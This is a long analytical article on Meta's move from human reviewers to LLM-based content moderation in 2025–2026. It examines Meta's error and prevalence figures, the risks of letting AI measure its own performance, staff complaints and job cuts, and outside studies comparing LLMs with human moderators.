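Better labelling could also explain some of the gain. If Instagram's true precision had been 93% throughout, labellers who got 6% of items wrong would have estimated it at 88%, because most removed items would have been real violations and most labelling errors would therefore have made correct removals look like mistakes. If training had reduced their error rate to 1%, their estimate would have risen to 92%. Meta improved reviewer training in the second half of 2025. It said this had changed how people labelled prevalence samples, but did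 not say whether the same people labelled the precision samples.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had been removing too much content. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* lists the main changes. Meta would limit its automated filters to illegal content and severe violations, and wait for a user report before acting on milder ones. It would require more confidence before removing anything, and drop some restrictions on speech about topics such as immigration and gender.

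Four months later, Meta explained how it had halved its mistakes in the United States. It audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many errors so it could work on them. It gave other classifiers more signals to improve their accuracy. It also raised the thresholds for removal, in some cases requiring several layers of review.

Only some of this involves better judgement. The extra signals could help a classifier tell a threat from a joke, and a second review can catch a mistake in the first. Turning off a bad system or raising a threshold reduces mistakes mainly by removing less. For example, a company might have two systems:

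| | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 800 | 40 | 95% |
| System B | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Both | 1,000 | 140 | 86% |

If the company turns off System B, wrongful removals fall by 71% and precision rises from 86% to 95%. These changes aren't evidence that the company has become better at recognising violations, because System A is no better than before and 100 posts that break the rules now stay up. Turning off System B may still be a good decision, since half of its removals were wrong.

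EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's removals fell by as much as 50%, including for hateful content and bullying. If Meta removed half as many posts under a rule and the same share of them were mistakes, its mistakes under that rule would also halve. Meta said it had acted on less content in a range of policy areas, partly because of its moderation changes, and that appeals and restored posts had also declined. Fewer removals lead to fewer appeals even if accuracy stays the same, so these declines don't show that the remaining decisions were better.

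### Did more harmful content stay up?

Critics saw these changes as a trade-off that Meta had presented as progress. Social Media Today, a trade publication, wrote that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. It pointed to a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying and concluded that users were seeing more harmful posts. The drop isn't good evidence of this, because Meta had chosen to wait for user reports on milder violations, which would lower the proactive share even if people saw no more bullying than before.

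Meta answers that prevalence stayed largely stable, which is relevant because the company measures prevalence separately from enforcement. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) describes the traditional method of sampling content that people saw and sending it to reviewers in different languages and regions. At the time, the prevalence of hate speech was 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views. If Meta stops removing a kind of rule-breaking post, reviewers should still find it in the samples, and prevalence should rise.

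SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that Meta had also changed the rules. Reviewers can count only what the current rules forbid, so a post that Meta now allows disappears from the prevalence figure even though people still see it. For example, if views of what the old rules defined as hate speech rose from 10 to 14 in every 10,000, but the new rules allowed the content in four of those 14, measured prevalence would stay at 0.10%.

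SMEX also argues that prevalence looks low because Meta's systems now detect fewer violations. This argument is weaker, because the prevalence estimate doesn't depend on what those systems catch. Its point about the rules applies mainly to topics where Meta loosened them, and it makes comparisons with 2024 unreliable for those topics. Meta could settle the matter by having reviewers label the same samples under both versions of the rules.

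The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), an AFP story, reports on a study of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate compared comments from the six months before and after the changes and found that violent threats had quadrupled and harassment had more than doubled. Meta questioned the conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

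Both findings could be right. Comments aimed at 100 politicians are a tiny part of what Facebook's two billion daily users see, so threats against those politicians could quadruple without noticeably changing an average over all views. Meta's reply relies on that average, so it doesn't rebut the study's finding. But the study's comparison can't separate the effects of Meta's changes from those of a shift in the political climate.

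Meta's data include one large increase, in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook. In each of its five reports on 2025 and the first half of 2026, the company described prevalence as broadly consistent in most areas, with this category among the exceptions.

| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
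| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new workflows, which changed the labels |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half. Some of the increase came from changes in labelling, so people's actual exposure may have grown by less. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the changes made to reduce mistakes, which confirms part of what Meta's critics said about this type of content. Meta then took steps to limit the damage, including better guidance on enforcement.

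### Less nudity, more violence in 2026

The best site-wide evidence for the new AI is that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell by nearly 30%, from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta says it achieved this by "deploying LLMs to close enforcement gaps". That suggests the models found posts that the older systems had missed, as Meta said they had in its solicitation test.

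If the fall is real, users saw substantially less of this content. But Meta could have achieved that by removing more borderline posts, without the LLMs having better judgement. If nudity were a small share of removals, any extra mistakes would barely affect site-wide precision. To rule this out, Meta would need to show that precision for nudity had held steady or improved.

Meta didn't report a similar fall on Instagram. It may have deployed the LLMs more widely on Facebook, or Instagram's enforcement may have had fewer gaps. Instagram's precision rose while its nudity prevalence stayed about the same, and Facebook had the opposite pattern. Meta may have used the models to catch more violations on Facebook and to make fewer mistakes on Instagram, but it hasn't said so.

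Violent and graphic content increased on both apps over the same period. Meta describes the rise as 0.05%, meaning percentage points, and attributes it to real-world events. Prevalence rose by about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram, where it went from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%.

Meta attributes the good result to its technology and the bad one to outside events. Both explanations are plausible. A war produces a lot of graphic footage, and better AI would not stop people from posting it. But the amount of nudity that people post can change too, and the LLMs may have been less effective against violence than Meta hoped. Meta could test the first explanation by comparing countries or groups of users that got the LLMs at different times. It could test the second by checking whether graphic content rose most in the places and languages closest to the events.

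### When AI also measures prevalence

Meta may have changed how it measures prevalence at the same time, since it said in March 2026 that AI would help with this in its next reports. Those reports, *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026), include the enforcement report that shows the fall in nudity. In that report's main findings, Meta credits LLMs with the fall but doesn't mention whether AI helped label the samples.

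Some uses of AI in measurement carry little risk. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use the company's enforcement models only to choose which posts to sample. Posts the models score as risky are more likely to be sampled, but a statistical adjustment gives them less weight, so the estimate still represents what people saw. Every post has some chance of selection, even one scored as harmless.

Labelling is riskier, because small errors have large effects when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues give the relationship:

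measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

Recall and the false positive rate here describe the person or AI system labelling the samples. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nudity that breaks the rules always makes up 0.08% of views. Human labellers recognise 90% of it and wrongly label 3 in 10,000 other views as violations, so they would measure a prevalence of 0.10%. An AI labeller with the same recall that wrongly labels only 3 in 100,000 other views would measure 0.075%. This drop is about the same as the fall Meta reported, although users would be seeing just as much rule-breaking nudity as before.

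There is no evidence that this happened. But it is a realistic possibility, because in three consecutive reports on 2025, Meta attributed increases in the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram wholly or largely to changes in measurement or labelling.

A company that knows how common labelling errors are can correct for them by rearranging the formula to solve for true prevalence. In the example, people mislabel innocent content so rarely that checking 10,000 innocent views would find only about three errors. With so few errors, chance could make the estimated error rate far too high or too low, and the correction would be unreliable.

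A different problem arises when the enforcing and measuring systems share errors. For example, 10,000 of 10 million potential views might be of posts that sell sex. The enforcing model detects the posts behind 8,000 of those views, and Meta removes them before anyone sees them. The other 2,000 views are of posts that the model misses because they use new slang, so true prevalence is about 0.02%. Human labellers who recognise nine in ten of these posts would estimate 0.018%. If the same model labelled the samples, it would miss these posts again and the estimate would be zero.

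Once sellers notice that the slang works, more of them will use it. Views of their posts might climb back to 10,000, which would return true prevalence to 0.1%. The model's estimate would still be zero, so the company would appear to have solved the problem.

Measuring with a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Two models trained on the same past decisions may both miss the same slang or misread the same dialect. An AI that checked its own removals would label nearly all of them correct, so its estimated precision would be close to 100% however many posts it had wrongly removed. Meta says people currently label the precision samples, and it said in its March announcement that human experts would remain in charge of "measuring performance".

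Dobi and colleagues reduce these risks by checking their LLM against human judgment. Before they publish a new prevalence measure, they compare the model's results with the majority vote of three human labels, and they keep monitoring its decisions afterwards. They are especially suspicious of sudden increases, because false positives tend to push the estimate up when violations are rare. When an alert goes off, they have the model relabel the same posts and send the most influential apparent violations to specialists.

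Errors that both systems share need a different check, because they make prevalence look too low. Specialists would need to examine posts that both systems had labelled harmless, including many with low risk scores. This would take a lot of reviewing, since nearly all such posts really are harmless. To check the fall in nudity, Meta could more simply have both people and AI label the samples from the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If both found a drop of nearly 30%, the change in method couldn't explain it.

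## What happened as AI took over more of the reviewing?

In March 2026, Meta said it would move to its new AI systems over "the next few years". By June, LLMs had already replaced about half of its requests for human review, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Meta then gave average figures comparing the models with human reviewers, and the gains were far smaller than in the solicitation test.

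### Half of the requests for human review

The newspaper's four sources said Meta had sped up its plans to have LLMs check posts and ads. It wanted to replace more than 90% of human reviews for some types of content by the end of the year.

A review request is presumably a case that Meta's systems would otherwise have sent to a person. Older software already handled most cases without human review, so half of these requests is a much smaller share of all decisions. If software had been handling 80 of every 100 cases and people the other 20, LLMs would now be handling ten of those 20. If LLMs handled 90% of the requests, people would be left with two.

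Summaries of the story disagree about when LLMs took over half of Meta's human reviews. The Decoder puts it in 2025, but Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, from Ukraine, and 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from China, both say it happened "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is almost certainly right. In May 2025, Meta was only beginning to see LLMs outperform people in a few areas, and in March 2026 it still said it was "experimenting" with the new systems. It probably wouldn't have used that word if LLMs had taken over half the reviews the year before.

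Half is also the latest figure available. The Guardian published its own investigation of Meta's moderation in November, but reports on it don't include a newer figure, so it's unclear how close Meta has come to 90%.

Meta's 90% target referred to review requests for only some types of content, but *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presented it as a share of jobs. Meta could automate most of those requests and still keep many of its reviewers to handle harder cases or check the AI's work.

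### From Gemini to Muse Spark

Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and user support, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Muse Spark was the first in a series from Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Meta didn't name the model behind its March results, so those results may come from a system it has since replaced.

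A new model can change which posts Meta removes even if it is as accurate as the old one. Suppose two models review the same 100 posts and each judges 90 correctly. If they are wrong about different posts, they disagree about 20 of them, and some users will lose posts that the first model would have left up. Meta promised in March to test every model before deployment, which should include replacements, but it hasn't published separate results for Gemini and Muse Spark.

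Heise reports that the LLMs learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. These are probably better examples than first decisions because someone has looked at the post again, but they cover only disputed cases. When a sex educator gives up on an appeal and rewrites the post, the LLMs get no example of the mistake.

### Smaller gains than in March

Meta told the Financial Times that in tests since March, LLMs had on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. As in March, Meta didn't define "mistake". The table applies the new averages to the earlier example, in which 200 of 10,000 posts break a rule, and again treats the mistake rate as the share of removals that were wrong.

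| | People | AI, average result | AI, solicitation result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 80 | 88 | 160 |
| Violations missed | 120 | 112 | 40 |
| Innocent posts removed | 20 | About 18.5 | About 14 |
| Wrong share of removals | 20% | 17.4% | 8% |

With the average result, the AI catches eight more violations than people and wrongly removes one or two fewer posts, but it still misses more than half of the violations. If Meta was also counting misses as mistakes, wrongful removals would fall further, to about ten. Either improvement would help a company that judges millions of posts a day, but neither is close to the solicitation result.

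Both sets of figures can be accurate. They differ partly because AI can double the number of violations found only where human reviewers miss at least half. If reviewers already find 80% of the posts that break some other rule, even a perfect AI could find only 25% more. Reviewers may have missed a large share of solicitation posts because of their slang and coded offers. Meta may also have picked one of its best results to publish in March.

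An average can also hide large differences between rules. Suppose Meta tested ten rules and gave each equal weight. If the AI caught twice as much solicitation as people did, the average gain would be 10% even if it found no more violations of the other nine rules. A 60% cut in solicitation mistakes would contribute six percentage points to the 13% average cut in mistakes. The other nine rules would then need an average cut of only about 8%, and the AI could be worse than people on some of them.

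Meta didn't say how it weighted the average, which can greatly change the result. For example, the AI might raise the number of solicitation posts caught from 100 to 200 and the number of bullying posts caught from 1,900 to 2,000. Adding the posts together gives a gain of 10%, but averaging the two percentage gains gives 53%.

Small gains also take a bigger test to confirm. Meta would need to check about 3,500 removals by people and as many by AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 17.4% in the share of removals that are wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. Meta has enough posts for this, but its own researchers have described getting a few hundred expert labels a week, and at that rate 7,000 would take months.

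The two averages haven't changed since June. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, repeated them in July. In November, Meta gave the Guardian the same numbers and attributed them to its "latest tests". New tests could have produced identical results, but Meta may have reused the June figures, which may not reflect the switch to Muse Spark or five more months of use.

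These averages also can't show whether Meta kept its March promise to let AI take the lead only after it had done better in all of Meta's tests. Meta would have to publish results for each rule and language to show that.

### What staff told reporters

Employees told the Financial Times in June that the rollout was too fast. One said the models were still removing harmless posts or "shadow-banning" them (hiding them without telling the author), and that there was too little oversight. Staff also complained that Meta had too few measures of how well the models performed. Meta rejected this criticism, according to heise.

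Shadow-banning is a particular concern because it may not appear in Meta's figures for wrongful removals. Users may notice only that fewer people are responding to their posts, and they can't appeal if they don't know about the decision.

By November, the complaints were harsher. Staff told the Guardian that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and took down legitimate posts. One called the situation "really a mess" and had found that certain teams they tried to contact no longer existed, Dupré reports. Another said it was now much harder for users to get a mistake fixed, even if they knew someone at the company.

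Anonymous employees are good witnesses to some of this because they would know whether a team had disappeared or whether anyone was checking the model's decisions. A company is unlikely to volunteer this information, and named employees could lose their jobs for sharing it. The anonymous accounts are consistent with each other, although the two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people.

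But employees are poorly placed to judge whether mistakes have become more common overall. Meta was already wrongly removing hundreds of thousands of items a day in 2025, so anyone who handled complaints would have seen many mistakes under the old system too. Employees who speak to reporters may also be unhappier than their colleagues, particularly during layoffs. If AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people, it still makes 87% as many, so staff would still see plenty of them.

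It can also be hard to tell which system made a mistake. In July, the New York Times reported on people who had wrongly lost their accounts. Roberts replied that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are evidence of problems with Meta's automation, but they don't show that the new AI is worse than people.

Meta's averages don't resolve the complaint about languages, because the AI could make fewer mistakes overall but more in smaller languages. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely spoken languages and 10 in smaller ones. If the AI makes 67 and 20, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the smaller languages. Outside research on how AI moderates different languages is better evidence here than Meta's averages or a few employees' impressions.

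### The complaint about political bias

Some employees also suggested that opaque AI systems could obscure contentious decisions about political content, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). This concern has some basis, because to change how thousands of reviewers treat a political slogan, Meta has to send them new guidance, which some of them may question or leak. With an LLM, a few people could change the instructions and affect every post at once. That would make bias easier to hide, but it isn't evidence that Meta's system is biased.

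The same article cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. The group counts only the cases it knows about, and more users may have learned that they could contact it. There may also have been more political disputes. The figures don't show whether the new AI made the decisions or how many of the takedowns were wrong.

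Meta told the Guardian that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and called claims of political bias "baseless". It also said that users can appeal. Meta's figures on mistakes don't show whether its enforcement is biased, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall while making more of them against one side. A better test would be to give the AI pairs of posts that differ only in the party or cause they support, then compare how often it removes posts from each side.

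### Savings and job cuts

The Financial Times reported that replacing human review with LLMs could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Its sources linked the change to a wider effort to cut costs while Zuckerberg spends heavily on AI. Meta said the aim was to make better use of a fast-improving technology, not to save money.

Meta could want both to save money and to improve enforcement. Its interest in saving money makes the rollout weaker evidence that AI is better than people, though it doesn't make the AI less accurate. A company that can save billions has good reason to adopt a system that is only as good as its reviewers, or even slightly worse.

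On 20 May, a month before the newspaper's report, Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) puts this at about 8,000 jobs. Meta would also move 7,000 employees to AI projects and eliminate some management roles, according to an internal memo described in The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026). Meta had planned another round of layoffs for November but called it off, according to a Reuters investigation that Gergely summarizes in *The Pulse*.

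These figures cover the whole company, and most of the people affected probably did not work on moderation. Constantin reports that some of those laid off had been judging whether accounts broke the rules or handling appeals. Umar Ruhi, a professor at the University of Ottawa, also lists content operations among the roles Meta cut. He sees the layoffs as partly a genuine reorganisation around AI and partly "AI-washing", in which a company blames AI for cuts made for other reasons. Neither says how many reviewers lost their jobs.

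The Guardian's sources described larger cuts in moderation than in the company as a whole. According to the passage quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Dupré misreports this as teams that still have half or two-thirds of their staff. For a team of 30 that lost two-thirds, Dupré's version would leave 20 people instead of ten.

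Contractors lost work first, because Meta didn't renew its contracts with some of their employers. There is no public total for these job losses. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta abruptly ended a major contract in February, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work. Annotators label data for AI, so these workers may not have been reviewing posts, and they lost their jobs before the March announcement.

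Reviewers on smaller teams aren't necessarily overworked. If LLMs take half of a team's cases and Meta cuts half of the team, each remaining person has as many cases as before. If Meta cuts two-thirds, each has 50% more. Even if each person's caseload stays the same, the work may be harder, because the LLMs will probably have taken the simplest cases.

Having fewer people do this work also has a benefit. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that moderation repeatedly exposes people to the worst material online and can traumatise them. An AI no more accurate than people would still spare them some of that exposure. This is a good reason to automate the review of graphic violence, but a weaker one for disputes about satire or political speech.

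### A smaller team is easier to beat

Job cuts can also make the AI look better without improving it, if they make the human reviewers worse. In the 10,000-post example, suppose hurried reviewers catch only 70 violations after the cuts, down from 80, and wrongly remove 25 innocent posts, up from 20. The AI still catches 88 and wrongly removes about 18.5. It now catches 26% more violations than the reviewers, compared with 10% before, and the share of its removals that are wrong is 34% lower than theirs, compared with 13% before.

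Reviewers' scores can fall even if nobody makes more mistakes. For example, a team might be right about 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones. If half its cases are easy, it scores 85%. Once AI takes the easy cases, the same people score 75%.

Lower scores for reviewers would also weaken Meta's promise to deploy AI only when it outperforms current methods, because the AI could meet that standard with a lower score.

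Meta also needs experienced people to check the AI. If it rechecks 1,000 removals and finds that 90% were correct, the margin of error is about two percentage points. If a third as many people check a third as many removals, the margin is more than three points. In the example, the error rates of the AI and the reviewers, meaning the share of their removals that were wrong, differ by only 2.6 points, so a small audit could easily fail to detect the difference or show it reversed. Meta's models also learn from appeal decisions, so cutting the people who hear appeals would leave fewer new decisions to learn from.

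There is no public evidence that Meta has cut its audit staff, and the company promised in March to strengthen its team of specialists. Its published averages were the same in June and November, so they show no widening gap. This is mildly reassuring only if Meta repeated the tests for November instead of reusing the June figures.

Meta could avoid most of these problems by keeping a small group of experienced reviewers solely for testing. They would need a manageable workload, enough time for each post and a regular supply of new cases in many languages. If the AI outperformed that group, job cuts could not explain the result.

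## How do AI and human moderators compare in outside tests?

Meta hasn't released its AI's decisions for outsiders to check, but other companies and university researchers have compared LLMs with people on the same content. Their results are less favourable to AI than Meta's. In the four comparisons in the table below, some models had higher recall than people and others had higher precision, but none had both. Meta reports that its systems find more violations and make fewer mistakes, for solicitation and on average.

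In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. They work for Zefr, which helps advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable videos. Pinterest ran two of the other tests. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) tested models on adult content. Dobi and colleagues tested newer models on two unnamed policies. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared models with the social network Bluesky's moderation service, which combines software with human moderators.

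| Test | Model (release year) | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levi and colleagues, videos | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | Precision 98%, recall 97% | Precision 84%, recall 98% |
| | GPT-4o (2024) | Same | Precision 94%, recall 83% |
| Tian and colleagues, adult content | GPT-5 (2025) | One trained reviewer | Precision 8 points lower, recall 14 points higher |
| Dobi and colleagues, first policy | GPT-5.4 (2026) | One trained reviewer | Precision 2 points higher, recall 8 points lower |
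| | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Same | Precision 4 points lower, recall 4 points higher |
| Majumdar and colleagues, random posts | Gemini 3.5 (2026) | Bluesky's service: precision 100%, recall 12% | Precision 55%, recall 67% |
| | GPT-5.6 (2026) | Same | Precision 31%, recall 58% |

Pinterest doesn't publish absolute scores, so its rows show differences in percentage points.

### Who the people were

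The human reviewers in the video test look almost perfect, partly because of how Zefr scored them. They watched up to a minute of each video and decided, for example, whether it showed drugs, alcohol or tobacco. A senior colleague then checked a sample of their decisions to produce the human score. If a video could reasonably go either way, the reviewer's answer probably stood, and a model that disagreed was marked wrong.

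Some of the models' errors were obvious, though. Two models flagged a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn-care company, as drug content. In another case, all six models correctly recognised a fictional serial killer, while the senior colleague had to correct the reviewer's wrong decision.

The models were much cheaper than human reviewers. Reviewing the videos cost $974 with people, $419 with GPT-4o and $56 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. That is about 65 cents a video for people and 4 cents for Gemini.

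Pinterest's tests are fairer because policy experts supplied the reference labels and the human competitor was a trained non-expert reviewer. Its adult-content test is also the closest of these to Meta's solicitation result. In that test, changing GPT-5's prompt had an effect similar to moving a threshold, reducing one kind of error and increasing the other. With a prompt that balanced the two, GPT-5 caught 13.5 percentage points more of the adult content than the reviewer, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. With a prompt designed to avoid wrongful flags, its false positive rate was half a point lower than the reviewer's, but it caught 10 points less of the adult content than the reviewer did.

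This test also supports part of Meta's claim. One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had recall 22.5 points above the reviewer's. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the reviewer must have missed at least 22.5% of the adult content. This makes it believable that Meta's reviewers miss a lot of solicitation. But the same model wrongly flagged far more innocent items than the reviewer did, and its false positive rate was 48 points higher. Pinterest deliberately includes many difficult cases in its test set, so the model's false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary posts.

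Pinterest also tested a majority vote of three human reviewers, which had higher precision and recall than a single reviewer on adult content and on both unnamed policies. No model did this, and neither did a majority vote of three LLM answers. An AI that outperforms one reviewer may therefore still do worse than three. Meta hasn't said how many people judged each post in its comparisons.

However, the vote of three LLM answers came close to the single reviewer. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.8 points lower on one policy and 0.6 points lower on the other. Pinterest had previously used three people per item to measure how much adult content users see. Tian and colleagues report that switching to an LLM cut the cost to less than a thirtieth. For that saving, a company could sensibly switch even if the AI were slightly worse than its reviewers.

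### How the choice of posts changes the result

Bluesky's moderators probably never saw most of the violations they missed, so the service's recall of 12% doesn't show how well they recognise violations. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random from the whole network. Two of them labelled each post, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 27 posts broke the rules, and Bluesky's service had flagged about three of these. Moderators not seeing the posts could also explain Meta's solicitation result.

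The scores are also imprecise because there were only 27 violations. Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of them, which is consistent with a true recall between 48% and 81%.

The same Gemini model did much better on posts chosen for their similarity to ones Bluesky had already flagged. About 35% of the chosen posts broke the rules. Gemini's precision rose from 55% to 80%, and its recall rose from 67% to 87%. If Meta tested its AI on posts that its older software had already flagged, the results would look better than they would across all of Facebook.

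Subjective rules limit how well either people or AI can score. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, asked seven models which English-language Bluesky posts were rude. The models included GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 (all 2025). The seven models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91% of posts. Two of the researchers also labelled the posts, and pairs of human judges agreed on 83% to 92%. So the models differed from the moderators about as much as people differed from each other.

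On posts where all the human judges agreed, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude ones and correctly cleared 91% to 96% of the rest. A company that excludes disputed posts from its test will therefore report higher accuracy than its users experience.

### Written rules or past decisions

An LLM can follow a written policy or learn the policy from past decisions. On Bluesky, adding detailed rules to short definitions roughly halved how many posts models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Gemini 3.5 did about as well with examples of past decisions in place of the detailed rules (an F1 of 0.59, against 0.60), but this cost 2.7 times as much because the model had to process the examples with every new post.

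Training a model on past decisions can make a bigger difference. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a TikTok system built on a small language model from 2023. Before training, it scored 23 out of 100 on a measure that averages precision over different levels of recall. After training on human-labelled videos, the best version scored 69. In live tests, the full system acted on 41% more videos than before, and precision improved by 19%.

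That result makes Meta's claims more plausible, since it shows that a trained model can find more violations while also being more precise. But TikTok compared the system with its older software, not with human moderators.

TikTok's system also keeps LLM costs down by using a simpler program to screen out 97.5% of videos as low-risk, so the LLM judges only the rest. Without such a filter, the bill would be large even for a small network. Majumdar and colleagues spent $26 to $49 to run Gemini 3.5 on 4,000 posts, so running it on the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts they collected over ten months would cost roughly $7 million to $14 million. However, the LLM can't catch violations that the filter screens out.

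### How close are these models to Meta's?

None of these tests included Muse Spark, the model Meta has been moving to, and all the models they tested are at least a generation old. Meta has also trained its systems on its own reviewers' decisions, while most of these tests used general-purpose models given only a prompt. For both reasons, the outside results probably understate what Meta's AI can do. They are better evidence of problems that any such system faces, such as low precision when violations are rare.

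Specialised training doesn't always help, however. Meta designed its published safety model, Llama Guard, mainly to check conversations with chatbots. Majumdar and colleagues ran the 2025 version, Llama Guard 4, on 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. The human labellers found nothing wrong with any of the posts, but the model flagged 15%. When given Bluesky's rules, Llama Guard 4 flagged about 4%, while the general Llama model that Meta built it from flagged only 2%. This suggests that a model can perform poorly outside the job it was trained for, but it doesn't measure Meta's enforcement, since Meta hasn't said that it uses Llama Guard on Facebook or Instagram.

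Studies of AI scam detection have mixed results, and most don't compare models with professional reviewers. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) reports F1 scores of only about 65% for the larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B from 2024. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two commercial models recognised scam scenarios with 97% and 87% accuracy, but Gemini also labelled 351 legitimate messages as scams.

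*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that LLMs often detect text messages built around a link, such as fake postal notices, but struggle to detect scams that begin as a conversation. Meta's AI could therefore be very good at catching attempts to steal logins, which usually rely on a link, and still miss a scammer who spends weeks pretending to be a friend.

### What covering 98% of people online means

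Meta's language claim is about coverage. An LLM will return an answer for a post in almost any language, so a company can cover a language without knowing how often those answers are right. If about six billion people are online, covering 98% of them still leaves out 120 million.

Wider language coverage could still be an improvement. Meta had no Irish-language reviewers in 2025, and it says the new systems can increase capacity in any language as needed. A mediocre AI may protect Irish speakers better than no reviewer, provided it doesn't remove many posts that break no rules.

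Accuracy is likely to vary by language. About a third of the videos in Zefr's test were in English, and Levi and colleagues found that the models generally did worse on the rest, although they don't give scores for each language. All the models labelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug, alcohol or tobacco content. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes AfriHate, a collection of hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages labelled by native speakers. Models' performance on it depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate researchers also point to cases in which platforms barely moderated content and others in which they censored posts because of a keyword taken out of context.

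One cause is that LLMs split text into short pieces. Software designed around English may break a word in another language into many fragments, which makes its meaning harder for the model to learn. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing severe drops in performance in Amharic and Sepedi. Amharic has tens of millions of speakers, so Meta's 98% may well include it. Models also do worse when people type Indian languages in Latin letters, as many do online, even when the models seem to interpret the message correctly. These findings concern LLMs in general, not only moderation.

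The 98% figure also doesn't reflect differences within a language. A speaker of African American English counts as covered because Meta covers English. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites an audit in which several LLMs rated the same content as more toxic in African American English than in Standard American English.

Slurs that a group has reclaimed are another difficult case. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared safety models' judgements of posts containing these slurs with the majority view of human annotators, on a scale where zero means agreement no better than chance. One model, WildGuard, scored zero or below on posts containing an anti-gay slur. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, put reclaimed and hateful uses into largely the same categories. Newer general models may do better, but a system with this weakness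 would remove posts by the people that rules against slurs are supposed to protect.

Meta could report precision for each language instead of the coverage figure. If precision is around 90%, Meta could estimate it to within about three percentage points by checking 400 removals per language, or 40,000 across 100 languages. Meta can afford that, but the checkers would need to know each language and its slang. To test the AI in languages where it has no reviewers, Meta would have to hire some. The results would also help test employees' complaints that the AI struggles outside English.

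### Letting AI decide the clear cases

Many companies want AI to settle the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to people. This works only if the model is more likely to be wrong when it is less confident.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six fairly small models, mostly from 2024, on about 1,400 English items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. When the least confident half of Gemma-2-9B's decisions went to people, its error rate fell from 17% overall to 8% on the rest. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from 32% to 25%.

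Correcting overconfidence doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model is 99% confident about one post and 95% confident about another, and a correction lowers these figures to 85% and 75%. The new figures may be more realistic, but the second post still goes to a person first, even if the model was wrong about the other one. Hu found that such a correction shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of three to six without changing the order of the posts or any decisions.

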